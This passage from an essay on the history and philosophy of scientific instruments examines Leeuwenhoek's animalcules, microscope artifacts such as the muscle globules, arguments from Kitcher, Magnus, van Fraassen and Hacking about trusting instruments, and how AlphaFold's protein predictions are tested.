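If a flaw in the lens had produced the moving specks, Leeuwenhoek should have seen them in fresh rainwater too. The animals also responded to what he added to their water. They soon died when he mixed in a lot of water in which pounded pepper had soaked for an hour or two, but they lived when he added only a little.

Leeuwenhoek once inferred a detail before he saw it. In the pepper-water, large oval animals seemed to lie still, yet the small ones near them moved away as a feather does when someone blows on it. He concluded that the large ones must have many feet, and on 1 June he could make out very thin legs. This is weaker evidence than the empty dish, because by then he expected legs and had already seen feet on similar animals in rainwater.

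Van Leeuwenhoek did not find animals everywhere. People had told him that minute creatures had been seen in the air in Rome. He answered, in a passage missing from the printed English version, that he had looked many times and had found no creatures in the air that were too small to see with the naked eye.

### What the ministers and the notary could vouch for

According to *1677*, a page on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek, the Royal Society heard the letter in parts during February 1677 and twice asked Leeuwenhoek for his method so that members could confirm what he had seen. On 29 March the Society also asked Nehemiah Grew, a physician who studied plants under the microscope, to look for the animals in similar water, but he did not find any.

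Leeuwenhoek's reply, *Monsieur Leewenhoecks Letter to the Publisher*, explained how he counted but not how he made his microscopes, which he said he could not yet communicate. He took a drop the size of a millet seed, drew it up into a very thin glass tube, and looked at one short stretch of the tube at a time. If he saw a thousand animals in a thirtieth of the drop, he estimated thirty thousand in the whole drop. He compared this to estimating the size of a flock of running sheep from its width and length. He also wrote that a visitor with excellent eyesight saw more than a thousand animals in one such stretch. Leeuwenhoek then told him that it also held two or three much smaller kinds, which the visitor could not see because Leeuwenhoek viewed them with another microscope that he kept to himself.

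Instead of his method he offered witnesses. In October he sent statements from eight people who had looked through his microscope at pepper-water.

| Witnesses | Date in 1677 | What they reported | Animals in a drop the size of a millet seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictus Haan and Henricus Cordes, Lutheran pastors | 18 May | At least 200 in one of 50 parts of the tube | 10,000 |
| Robert Gordon, medical student | 2 June | An estimate for the whole drop | 20,000 |
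| Aldert Hodenpijl of Delft | 13 August | Hundreds in each of 70 parts | More than 30,000 |
| Johannes Boogert, notary; Robert Poitevin, physician; W. van der Burch, lawyer | 21 August | More than 500 in each of 90 parts | 45,000 |
| Alexander Petrie, pastor of the English church in Delft | 30 August | Too many to count; none moved after Leeuwenhoek added vinegar | More, it seemed to him, than Leeuwenhoek had claimed in March |

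The statements are good evidence that eight people saw a great many things moving in the tube, but they are poor counts. Leeuwenhoek admitted asking the witnesses to write down only half the number they thought they saw, because he feared that nobody would believe the full one. He then took the highest figure and multiplied it by 92 to get from a volume of water the size of a millet seed to an ordinary drop. Readers had only his word for the next step, which was to double the result to include animals too small for the witnesses to see. This gave a total of 8,280,000.

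The witnesses also could not vouch for the animals' true size from the view alone. Haan, Cordes and Hodenpijl wrote that some were as big as a louse. They must have meant how big the animals looked through the lens, because thirty thousand lice would not fit into a millet seed. To work out the real size, they needed either the magnification, which Leeuwenhoek had not published, or something of known width in the same view. They could use the tube for this, since they could see without a lens that it was about as thick as a horsehair.

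A pastor or a notary could be honest and still not know whether the lens had produced what he saw. Petrie's statement is the most valuable because he asked for a test to prove that the animals were alive. Leeuwenhoek added a little vinegar to the water and put it back into the same tube. The specks were still there but no longer moved. Vinegar would not affect specks produced by the lens. It also would not affect lifeless dust that drifted with the water or jiggled as very small particles do, a motion the botanist Robert Brown studied in 1827.

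### Robert Hooke's three attempts

Oldenburg died in September 1677. On 15 October the Society asked Robert Hooke, who performed experiments at its meetings, to make a microscope that could match Leeuwenhoek's. Hooke had published the most famous book of microscope drawings, *Micrographia*, in 1665, but weak eyesight had since kept him from using microscopes for many years. *Hooke's Three Tries*, from Lens on Leeuwenhoek, gives the minutes of the November meetings.

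| Meeting | Water | Microscope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Ordinary pump water, no pepper | A good microscope and very thin glass tubes | Nothing |
| 8 November | Rainwater with whole black pepper, two or three days old | A better microscope, thinner tubes, adjustable lighting | Nothing |
| 15 November | Rainwater with a little whole black pepper, nine or ten days old | Very thin tubes, lit at an angle by a candle | "Great numbers of exceedingly small animals" |

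Hooke at first thought that the tubes mattered most, because a thin tube filled with water acts as a lens, which he supposed added to the microscope's power. He was right about the optics, but using better tubes and a better microscope on 8 November made no difference.

In the book he published the next year, Hooke listed what might have gone wrong. His microscope might have been worse than Leeuwenhoek's, or the light unsuitable. November might be too late in the year, or Holland might breed such animals better than England. He thought it most likely that the animals had not yet formed in the water when he first looked. Five or six days later, on a warm day, he examined the same water again and found "vast multitudes" of them. He tried other lights and lenses only after that, and saw still smaller kinds. Hooke described river water and the minutes mention rainwater, so they may refer to different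 batches, but in both accounts the pepper needed more time.

Leeuwenhoek's letter contained a clue to why others had failed to see the animals, which could take days to appear. He put pepper into snow-water on 26 April 1676, checked it repeatedly, and saw nothing alive until 6 May, ten days later. In other trials animals appeared after only two days, and he didn't say that waiting was essential, so somebody repeating his work could easily stop too soon. Grew's failure and Hooke's first two were therefore weak evidence about whether the animals existed, because a poor lens, pepper-water that was too fresh, or a false report would each have produced the same result.

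The failures made Hooke's success more convincing. Leeuwenhoek and Hooke both used glass lenses, and instruments with similar optics can share a fault, as the star discs show. But a fault that made swimming bubbles appear in pepper-water should have done so on the third day as well as the tenth.

Nine named members, including the architect Christopher Wren and Grew himself, saw the animals on 15 November, and the minutes recorded that "there was no longer any doubt". The minutes listed the members' names for the same reason that Leeuwenhoek had collected signatures, and anyone who was not in the room still had to take their word. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Validity of Process* therefore goes too far in taking the episode to mean that such matters were no longer settled by the word of credible men. The change was that Hooke had used his own microscope, pepper and English water, while Leeuwenhoek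 was in Delft. Like Galileo, Leeuwenhoek had forced others to build their own instruments by keeping his secret.

The members were less sure about sizes. They judged the animals to be a hundred thousand times smaller than a mite, because an animal looked as big as a mite through a lens that magnified a hundred thousand times in volume. In Hooke's manuscript of the minutes, which Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals* transcribes, the lens's magnification is given as at least a hundred times in diameter. A hundred times in diameter is a million times in volume, ten times the members' figure.

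They also disagreed about where the animals came from. Wren and others thought the animals arose without parents. Hooke thought they might hatch from eggs in the air or on the pepper, and Wren suggested baking the pepper to see if that would kill the eggs. As with Jupiter's moons, people could agree that the animals existed even when they explained them differently.

Very few people carried on the work. In a lecture of 1692, quoted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, Hooke complained that serious use of the microscope had shrunk "almost to a single votary, which is Mr. Leeuwenhoek", and that everyone else used it for amusement. He blamed a belief that nothing was left to discover, and a generation that cared only for discoveries that made money. He exaggerated somewhat. Two years later an English clergyman, John Harris, found four sorts of animals in a small drop of rainwater that had stood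 in his window for two months, and reported them in *Some Microscopical Observations of Vast Numbers of Animalcula Seen in Water*. But with so few observers, mistakes could go uncorrected for a long time. Some later writers supposed that Leeuwenhoek had secret instruments to see bacteria. Robertson reports that researchers have repeated many of his experiments in recent years and settled some of these disputes.

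### Globules in everything

Leeuwenhoek also saw things that were not there. In May 1677, while the Royal Society was still trying to confirm the animals he had reported, he wrote that the filaments of beef muscle consisted of globules so small that a million of them would not make one grain of sand. He had given the same size for the smallest animals in pepper-water. He also reported globules in hair, wheat, flea eggs and flea pupae.

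Leeuwenhoek reported animalcules and muscle globules in the same period and with equal confidence. They were about the same size, but only the animalcules were real. The animalcules had appeared in water that was empty days before, swum about, and stopped moving when he added vinegar. The globules lay still, and a blurred image could account for everything he saw of them.

Blood was a mixed case, because its red particles are real but not spheres. Hewson found that they were flat. In *On the Figure and Composition of the Red Particles of the Blood*, a paper read in 1773, he remarked that people had so generally taken them for spheres since Leeuwenhoek's time that almost every physiology book called them red globules.

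The largest claim came in 1823, when Henri Milne-Edwards, a young French naturalist, published a paper describing all animal tissues as made of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, contrasts him with the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of tissues around 1800 but distrusted the microscope and never used it.

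If muscle, nerve and skin all seem to consist of identical beads, either all tissues are made of the same basic unit or the microscope is producing the beads. Milne-Edwards could not tell which from his observations, and another microscope of the same quality would probably have shown the same beads.

### How Hodgkin and Lister removed the globules

Joseph Jackson Lister was a London wine merchant who improved microscopes in his spare time. His lenses were *achromatic*, meaning corrected for coloured fringes. An achromatic lens combines a convex lens of crown glass with a concave lens of flint glass, which spreads colours more strongly. The concave lens can cancel the colours of the convex one without cancelling all its focusing power. Telescope makers had managed this by 1760, but microscope lenses were much smaller and harder to correct. As late as 1824, the physicist Augustin Fresnel found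 that the newest achromatic microscopes were no better than the old kind at magnifications above 200.

In 1826 the instrument maker James Smith built a microscope to Lister's design. Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used it to examine blood and animal tissues, and in 1827 they published what they had seen. They found fibres in muscle where Milne-Edwards had reported globules. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, they also determined that blood cells are discs hollowed on both sides.

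Readers now had conflicting results from two microscopes, and a newer instrument is not always better. Lister's *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses*, a paper he presented in 1830, gives the reason for preferring his. Even a perfect lens turns a bright point into a small circle, which he found to behave much like the false disc of a star. The circles from neighbouring details run together, making some surfaces look spotty. He wrote that people had mistaken these spots for globules and had based "some ingenious speculations on organic matter" on an optical illusion.

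The cause is the diffraction that misled Riccioli. For a microscope, the finest detail that the lens can separate is roughly

*d* = 0.61 *λ* / sin *a*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *a* is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens takes in from the object. Anything much smaller than *d* appears as a spot about *d* wide, whatever its real shape. The table applies the formula, in green light, to lenses that Lister or Bracegirdle measured.

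| Lens | Full angle of the cone | *d* in millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Single achromatic lenses from Fraunhofer's workshop in Munich | 8° to 15° | 0.0048 to 0.0026 |
| Surviving lens of Lister's 1826 microscope | About 18° | 0.0021 |
| Two combined lenses by the London optician William Tulley | 38° | 0.0010 |
| Lister's trial combination of 1830 | 50° | 0.0008 |

Milne-Edwards's globules were 0.0033 millimetres across, the width of the diffraction spot that a lens admitting a cone of light of about 12 degrees would produce. Diffraction would explain why he found the same size in every tissue. It may not have been the only cause, since an uncorrected lens also blurs the image. Users reduced that blur by putting a small opening behind the lens, but this enlarged the diffraction spots, as it had in Riccioli's telescope.

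Lister could test his explanation with his own lens. When he narrowed its opening enough, he could no longer make out closely spaced lines that were plainly visible with the lens fully open. An observer could thus make real detail disappear by degrading a good microscope, much as the academicians in Florence had used poor telescopes to make a ring they knew to be whole look broken.

Bracegirdle photographed modern slides of muscle and blood through the actual 1826 microscope and got good images at a magnification of 450, with muscle clearly fibrous. The slides were stained, which gave them far more contrast than the fresh tissue that Hodgkin and Lister squashed flat. But the surviving lens is weak, and the case has room for two others that are now lost. The trial shows that someone using their microscope could tell fibres from globules, though not exactly how much Hodgkin and Lister saw.

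### How far the lenses were to blame

Bracegirdle says that Milne-Edwards's results were "due entirely to inadequate lenses". Other historians think the ideas of the time also played a part. *Fibres, Globules, Cells*, an article on William Blake and the science of his day, describes how eighteenth-century anatomists looked for one elementary unit of living matter, which some thought was the fibre and others the globule. John Pickstone's 1973 article "Globules and Coagula", which Bracegirdle cites, places the globules among the period's theories of how tissues form. Wilk, in *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis*, attributes the purely optical explanation to "some historians" and sets out to check it.

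"Entirely" seems too strong. Faulty lenses explain the spots and their equal size, but Milne-Edwards also had to interpret the spots as the units that make up tissues. Other anatomists, whose lenses were no better, favoured fibres instead. Bracegirdle also mentions that Milne-Edwards modified his conclusions shortly after 1823, which is hard to explain if the lenses alone determined them. Someone who expects a basic unit and sees equal spots in every specimen has less reason to suspect the instrument, so the theory probably made the artifact more convincing.

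### Butterfly scales and ruled glass

Microscopists in the 1820s needed to compare lenses without relying on disputed tissues. Astronomers tested telescopes on close double stars, and microscopists began to look for something similar. In 1827 the physician C. R. Goring described a set of *test objects* for achromatic microscopes, which are specimens with fine detail that only a good lens shows.

The favourite test objects were insect scales, which carry very fine, closely spaced lines. Lister recommended scales from the blue Menelaus butterfly and the cabbage white, which were already standard. The small oval scales of the twenty-plume moth had some of the closest lines he had seen, and no lens seemed able to resolve the lines on some scales of the springtail *Podura*. Because scales vary within a species, he advised people comparing two microscopes to view the same scale under both, at the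 same power and in the same light.

A scale was an imperfect test because people knew of its finest lines only through microscopes, so a lens that produced false lines might be mistaken for an excellent one. Lister warned that even some good lenses could show lines "which do not really exist" when the light came from certain directions. He also noticed that a badly corrected lens might show the lines sharply while the edge of the scale was blurred, or the reverse, and said that a good lens should show both sharply at once. Requiring a sharp edge helped because the scale's outline could be checked independently, even with a weak lens.

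In the 1840s the German instrument maker Friedrich Nobert produced a better test by using a machine to rule bands of parallel lines on glass. Each band was finer than the one before, and the machine's settings gave the spacing. Like the shrunken grids Hacking later described, Nobert's plates let a microscopist compare the image with something a person had made. The microscopist could count the lines in a band to check whether a lens showed too few or too many.

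## What the historical cases share and where they differ

Nobert's ruled glass let microscopists test a lens on lines of known spacing, but they still had to decide how far to trust that lens on muscle or blood. Everyone who trusted an early telescope or microscope had to make the same kind of decision. Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* (2001) sets out a general argument for trusting these instruments, called the Galilean strategy.

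### The argument and its premises

Kitcher was answering philosophers who think science gives people reason to believe only in what they can observe. As Magnus summarises their case, people should rely only on methods they can check independently, and since they can check a method only on observable things, they should suspend judgement about everything else.

Kitcher replied with the telescope. Once Galileo had shown people distant buildings in northern Italy, none of them worried that the telescope would fail in London or Amsterdam. Galileo then had to persuade them that the difference between Earth and sky mattered no more than the difference between Venice and London. Magnus turns this into an argument about any method:

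- *Record*: the method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what people can check without it and what they can't.
- *Boundary*: the reasons people currently have for thinking that this boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.
- *Conclusion*: the method also gives correct answers beyond the boundary.

Magnus thinks the argument is missing a premise. People may have no reason to expect trouble beyond the boundary simply because nobody has thought of one. He therefore adds a *continuity* premise, that there is some significant positive reason to expect success on checkable matters to carry over to matters that can't be checked.

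Kitcher thinks the doubter must show that a difference matters. Magnus replies that people ignored the difference between Venice and London because they had travelled and light behaved the same way wherever they went, not because no doubter had shown that the difference mattered.

For both the microscope and Galileo's telescope, Magnus says this reason is that the instrument stays the same. The same microscope can show a paramecium, a single-celled organism found in ponds, or the date on a penny. If the user changes the lens, the new one may still be made of the same kind of glass, ground in the same way.

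Magnus then uses the continuity premise against Kitcher, who wanted the Galilean strategy to support more than instruments. Kitcher argued that when people can later find out whether a successful theory was true, they usually find that it was, so success is also a sign of truth when nobody can find out. He knew that some successes are too easy to be evidence of truth. A man may give up smoking because he thinks it is bad for him, or because he thinks evil aliens will strike him down if he smokes, and either belief will work. So Kitcher counted only success at prediction and intervention, over a wide range of tasks that leave little room for error, and excluded success that depends on mistakes cancelling out.

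Magnus lets him have all these restrictions and still rejects the inference. Two uses of a microscope have a lens in common, but two successful theories have no material in common, because theories aren't made of anything. A good record for theories about visible things therefore needs some other reason behind it before it supports theories about invisible ones. (A trained AI model, which brings the same stored numbers to every question, falls somewhere between a lens and a theory.)

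### The premises applied to five reports

The table applies the three premises to five reports, using what people knew when they had to decide.

| Report | Record | Boundary | Continuity | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons around Jupiter, 1610 | Good on ships and buildings, poor on small lights, which sometimes looked double | Doubts about the aether had answers; doubts about small lights did not | Same telescope | Yes |
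| Discs of stars, 1651 | Good on buildings, planets and Jupiter's moons | Known doubts had answers | Same telescope and measuring method | No |
| Two bodies beside Saturn, 1612 | Good on buildings and Jupiter's moons | Other telescopes showed a different shape | Same telescope | No, it was a ring |
| Animalcules in water, 1677 | Good on mites, hairs and sand | Others had failed to see them, until Hooke succeeded | Similar lenses by the same maker | Yes |
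| Globules in muscle, 1823 | Good on larger objects | Experts knew that strong lenses gave poor images | Same microscope | No |

The continuity column hardly varies, because observers could say "it's the same instrument" about all five reports, three of which were false. Magnus offers this continuity only as an initial reason for trust, which further evidence could outweigh, but it turns out to be a weak one.

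Jupiter's moons also do worse in the table than the discs of stars. Someone relying only on these premises should have found Riccioli's discs easier to believe than Galileo's moons. The Jesuits in Rome seem to have recognized that the case for the moons was weak, since they did not accept the moons until they had watched them move.

So the specks' behavior settled the matter, and that behavior isn't among the premises. Behavior also settled the matter for the animalcules, while the muscle globules and the star discs did nothing that a lens could not produce. Saturn's appearance did change, and the ring became convincing because it explained the changes.

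This table can't be used to estimate a success rate. Its five reports are famous because something instructive happened to them, and it leaves out thousands of dull, correct observations.

The table also shows a small anachronism in Kitcher's account, as Magnus reports it. The account says Galileo's contemporaries had good reason to accept "the moons of Jupiter, the rings of Saturn, and all the rest", but nobody proposed a ring in Galileo's lifetime. Someone who fully trusted Galileo's telescope in 1612 would have believed that Saturn had two companions and, a few years later, that the stars had round discs.

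Most of the errors concerned what a thing was like, not whether it existed. Sirius exists but is not 18 arcseconds wide, and Saturn does have something on either side of it. Suárez (2009) defends a similar distinction in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*. He accepts the Galilean strategy as an argument that unobservable things exist, but does not conclude that our representations match them, even approximately. Even this position is slightly too strong for early instruments, which sometimes showed things that did not exist. Muscle contains no globules of the kind Milne-Edwards described, and Spica had no twin where Galileo's guests in Bologna saw one.

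### How the star discs passed the test

Suppose a careful astronomer in 1651 wanted to know whether to believe Riccioli's measurement of Sirius. By then, people had successfully used telescopes for forty years to view ships, buildings and Jupiter's moons, and to measure the widths of planets.

Astronomers couldn't dismiss the discs that telescopes showed for stars with the old objection that the heavens are different, because they accepted the telescopic widths of planets, which are also in the heavens. Riccioli had an answer to Kepler's objection that skilled observers saw no discs. Astronomers also couldn't attribute the discs to partisanship, since, as Graney and Grayson note, Marius and Galileo both took them for the bodies of the stars but drew opposite conclusions about the Earth's motion.

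The evidence for continuity went beyond the use of the same telescope, because Riccioli had measured Jupiter and Sirius by the same method. As far as anyone could tell, all three premises held, but the conclusion was wrong by a factor of about 3,000.

An important boundary separated objects wider than the telescope's blur from narrower ones, but nobody was arguing about it. Jupiter and a distant church were both wider than the blur, and the stars and a distant candle flame were both narrower, so the boundary did not separate Earth from sky. Astronomers had spent decades on the supposed boundary at the Moon, and when they disposed of it, they had dealt with every reason for doubt they knew of. The boundary premise requires only that, so it is easier to satisfy when people know of fewer reasons for doubt.

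Later astronomers had less excuse for trusting the discs, because Hevelius had printed Horrocks's report of stars vanishing behind the Moon. That report was a reason to distrust the discs, and no one had a good answer to it. When Cassini measured Sirius in 1717, he relied on an argument whose boundary premise had already failed.

Graney and Grayson defend the old measurements as valid data and argue that the mistake was in the interpretation. Repeating the measurements did not expose the mistake, because a telescope with a given opening shows much the same disc for the same star every time. A careful observer therefore gets consistent results that look accurate.

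### What continuity has to mean

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Experience generalized* that experience gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed, not from the human sense organs. This improves on Magnus's suggestion because it focuses on what happens to the light on its way rather than on what the lens is made of. But the connection also has to preserve the particular property that the observer reports. The light of Sirius had an unbroken path to Riccioli's eye, and it carried good information about the star's position and brightness but practically none about its width.

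People can easily miss a change in how an instrument works, as the history of the microscope shows. Magnus writes that there is no reason to think a microscope works differently on things just too small for the sharpest eyes, and he is right, but diffraction begins to dominate the image when things are much smaller. Hacking supposes that nobody understood how a microscope works until the German physicist Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873. Very fine lines in a specimen bend part of the light sideways, and they are missing from the image unless the lens collects some of this bent light as well as the light that comes straight through.

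One president of the Royal Microscopical Society went too far in taking this to mean that microscopic vision can't be compared with ordinary vision at all, since the two agree about mites. But a lens that shows a mite's hair correctly can still fail on detail a hundred times finer.

Hacking also points out that before Abbe, people had rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes, even though their theory of the instrument was poor and partly wrong. His later example is the field emission microscope, which physicists had used to make pictures of large molecules. They first thought the pictures were something like shadows, then learned that diffraction produced them, and went on trusting them. So an observer can reasonably trust an instrument without the right theory of it. But without Abbe's theory, early microscopists could not work out how far to trust what they saw.

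In the autumn of 1804 Herschel used a much better kind of continuity argument. The German astronomer Karl Harding had just discovered the asteroid Juno, and Herschel had made his tiny balls of silver and sealing wax because he wanted to know how large it was. He fixed some of them in a tree about 244 metres from his telescope and found that he could recognise a round body less than half an arcsecond wide. He then compared Juno with stars of about the same brightness, whose discs he knew to be false, and found at most a very slight difference. He also tried changing the telescope's opening, which would have distinguished a real disc from a false one, but Juno was too faint for that.

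Herschel therefore concluded only that Juno's disc could not be more than about three tenths of an arcsecond wide, and he did not publish a width. Modern figures put the asteroid's greatest apparent width at about that value, so his limit was good. He had tested the telescope on objects of that apparent size, made of both bright and dull materials, and he knew how its false discs behaved. Riccioli, by contrast, had based his trust in his telescope on objects whose apparent width was many times that of any star.

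### Van Fraassen's objection

Bas van Fraassen would stop the transfer at the limits of human perception. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he gives the example of a tree reflected in water. Anyone can look at both the reflection and the tree and work out how the two are related from where he stands. Those fixed relations justify calling the reflection a picture of the tree. But nobody can see a paramecium without a microscope, so someone who calls the microscope's image a picture of the animal is "postulating" that the same sort of relations hold, without having checked.

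Van Fraassen compares a microscope image to a rainbow. Many people can see a rainbow at once and cameras record it, so it isn't a private hallucination. But there is no physical arch in the sky, and two people in different places see the rainbow against different parts of the cloud. He calls such things "public hallucinations". Some of them, like the reflection of a tree, are images of real things, and others are not. Looking more closely at a microscope image will not show which kind it is.

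Everyone who used Riccioli's telescope could see the disc of Sirius and measure it. He knew that a wider image meant a wider object when he looked at planets, and he mistakenly assumed that the same was true of stars.

But van Fraassen's distinction between observable and unobservable things would not have prevented the mistake. If Jupiter's moons count as observable because people could travel there and look, so do the stars, while paramecia do not. His distinction therefore casts doubt on Leeuwenhoek's true report but not on the false report about the stars. Magnus mentions a related difficulty raised by Kitcher, who asked whether people in 1610 should have objected that space travel was still speculative.

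Van Fraassen holds that believing in paramecia and suspending judgement about them are both rational, because how far people go beyond their evidence is partly up to them. His example is the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who was convinced that light consisted of particles and proposed an experiment to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory. The result supported Fresnel. Van Fraassen thinks Poisson's belief was reasonable before the experiment, but that he could just as reasonably have had no opinion.

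Magnus connects this with William James's remark that the duty to gain truth and the duty to avoid error are always in conflict. Somebody who suspended judgement about Leeuwenhoek's animals in 1677 ran no risk of believing in animals that weren't there, but missed one of the great discoveries of the century. Van Fraassen would add that this person could still have used the idea, since he thinks people can accept a theory, plan experiments with it and act on it without believing that it is true.

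Van Fraassen doesn't much mind if readers disagree with him about optical microscopes, as long as they agree with him about electron microscopes. Magnus thinks this concession is hard to limit to optical microscopes, because once people trust those, they can compare an electron microscope with them on everything both can show, and then use the same argument to trust what only the electron microscope can show.

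Other philosophers have tried to answer van Fraassen by counting the microscope as part of seeing. In *Empiricism for cyborgs*, Toon (2014) imagines a Martian with the equivalent of a light microscope inside its head. Most people would say the Martian sees microbes, and it is hard to explain why a scientist would not see them merely because her microscope is outside her skull. Feser (2026) objects to the comparison with reflections. He describes seeing the books on his shelf through a martini glass, though not clearly where it still held liquid.

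These arguments may well show that people see things *through* a microscope, but they don't help anyone find artifacts. A Martian with Riccioli's telescope built into its head would see the stars as round discs, and would have less reason than Riccioli to suspect that the discs weren't real. Anyone who doubts what they see through the martini glass can move it out of the way and look again, but they can't check a microscopic specimen by removing the microscope.

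### Grids, needles and other microscopes

Hacking's reply, which uses shrunken, lettered grids, is more useful because it concerns how people find out whether an image is right. Magnus extends it to a series of grids, from ones anyone can read to ones too small for even the sharpest eyes. A microscopist could work down the series and find the same letters at each size. It would be strange if the real letters disappeared at exactly the size where human eyesight fails and the microscope began to produce false ones at that same size.

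One step in Hacking's argument looks circular. He says he knows the shrinking process is reliable because people can check the results with a microscope. On its own, this is no better than Roxanne checking her fuel gauge by looking at the fuel gauge. Van Fraassen published a reply to Hacking. Seager sides with van Fraassen but calls the reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" and tries to strengthen it.

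Hacking avoids the circularity by using other microscopes. He counts a dozen kinds that form images through unrelated physical processes, and they all show the same grid. Some use polarised light, some use light that the specimen gives off, and others use electrons. When he wrote, engineers were also building microscopes that used sound. A doubter would have to suppose that the shrinking process had gone wrong and that all these different microscopes had then produced the same false letters.

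This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the grid is real. It is weaker evidence that the same microscopes show living tissue accurately. Metal letters stand out sharply, but most living material is transparent, and a lens that shows the letters clearly might still make finer muscle fibres look like spots. To test whether a lens shows muscle accurately, a grid would need lines as fine and as faint as the fibres.

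Hacking also stresses what people can do to a specimen. A biologist pushes a tiny glass needle through the wall of a cell, turns a large screw by hand, and sees fluid come out at the needle's tip. She made the needle and is turning the screw, so she knows what should happen and when. Leeuwenhoek's test with vinegar was a cruder version of the same thing. Astronomers could not manipulate a star, but they could wait for the Moon to pass in front of it.

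These methods took a long time to develop. Hacking considers it "perfectly sensible" that Bichat kept microscopes out of his laboratory in 1800, since they mostly showed artifacts of their own optics. Serious debate about whether globules were real continued into the 1860s.

### How much agreement is worth

Hacking's dozen microscopes are persuasive because they are so different. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that five telescopes all show a speck beside a planet, that no such speck exists, and that each telescope had a probability of 0.2 of producing it through some fault of its own. If these faults are independent, the probability that all five telescopes show the speck is

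0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a fault in the shared design that makes every telescope show the speck. The probability becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003

or about 1 in 10. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of telescopes.

| Telescopes that agree | Independent faults only | With a 10 per cent chance of a common fault |
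|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.1003 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.1000001 |

A single telescope in the right-hand column is wrong with probability 0.28 instead of 0.2, but this makes little difference. If we lower the chance of separate faults so that each telescope is wrong with total probability 0.2, five telescopes still agree on the false speck with probability 0.1000.

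Suppose that a real speck would certainly show up in all five telescopes. If all faults are independent, the telescopes' agreement is then 3,125 times as likely when the speck is real as when it isn't. With the possible common fault, it is only about 10 times as likely. Someone who started at odds of 100 to 1 against the speck should end up at about 31 to 1 in favour in the first case, but still at about 10 to 1 against in the second. With the possible common fault, a thousand more telescopes of the same design should hardly change those odds.

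Adding one telescope of a different kind would help much more. If it can't have the common fault, but has the same 0.2 probability of producing the speck in its own way, the chance that all six telescopes show the speck by mistake is 0.1003 × 0.2, or about 0.02. This is about a fifth of the lowest chance that any number of similar telescopes could achieve.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have estimated the real ones. Telescopes were certain to share the fault that produced the star discs, because every round opening diffracts light. For Jupiter's moons, observers agreed on where four specks appeared on particular nights. Separate faults were very unlikely to match that closely by chance, and the specks' motion was evidence against a common fault.

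Instruments may also share a fault unrelated to their optics. In the twentieth century, electron microscopes showed folds of membrane inside bacteria. Biologists named these folds mesosomes and thought they helped with cell division and the copying of DNA. Microscopists commonly preserved cells with chemicals before looking at them, a step called fixation. Nanninga, in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that around 1967 he began to freeze and fracture cells of *Bacillus subtilis*, a common bacterium, and concluded that unfixed cells had no mesosomes. When he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, the mesosomes appeared. This suggested that fixation caused them, and more electron microscopes would have shown the same folds as long as their users prepared the cells in the same way. When he presented his results at conferences, he met disbelief and "sometimes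 outspoken hostility".

Biologists have since found similar folds in cells that were not chemically fixed. *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (2026) reports them in another bacterium, in images of cells frozen in a nearly natural state. Nanninga's experiment gave good reason to distrust the folds in fixed cells of *B. subtilis*, but it could not rule them out in other bacteria.

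## Protein structure prediction, tested on known structures and used on unknown ones

Nanninga could find out what chemical fixation did to bacteria because he had a second way of preparing them. Biologists who use AlphaFold, an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, are in at least as good a position, because they can check most of its predictions by experiment. But the experiments are slow, and people use most predictions without testing them.

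A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, and most proteins fold into a particular shape that largely determines what they do. Experimenters usually find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein, passing X-rays through it and working backwards from the pattern the X-rays form. This can take months or years, but reading a protein's amino acid sequence from a gene is quick, so biologists know far more sequences than shapes.

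AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where the atoms go. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. The program also collects related sequences from other species, because two amino acids far apart in the chain probably touch in the folded protein if they tend to change together during evolution. Researchers can check AlphaFold's predictions against the structures in the archive, but most of the 200 million predictions that DeepMind has published are for proteins outside it.

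### Contests with unpublished answers

Researchers test prediction methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers look for structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so competitors can't look up the answer, just as nobody in Rome could recite from memory the random letters on the telescope judges' sheets. Competitors see only the protein's sequence, and assessors compare their predictions with the experimental result.

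AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) quote the verdict that AlphaFold 2's accuracy was competitive with "the best experimental results". In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) date a dramatic change in their field to 2020 but argue that experiments are still necessary.

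John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, thinks trust in such models begins with testing. As Mihai reports in *AI Is Changing Science* (2026), he said people need to know what was in the training set, what the developers held out, and whether the test resembled how scientists would use the model. He also wants tests on future data, because a model learns from past data and people then use it on later problems. He rejected the idea that AlphaFold can only repeat shapes it has seen, since in tests it predicted proteins with novel folds about as accurately as other proteins.

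Crystallographers have found further evidence for this. An X-ray pattern lacks some of the information needed to rebuild a protein's structure. Crystallographers often fill the gap with a model of a similar protein, which works only if the model is close to the actual structure. The review *AlphaFold two years on* lists cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked after every model from the archive had failed, and one case in which the protein had a new fold.

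### What a confidence score of 90 is worth

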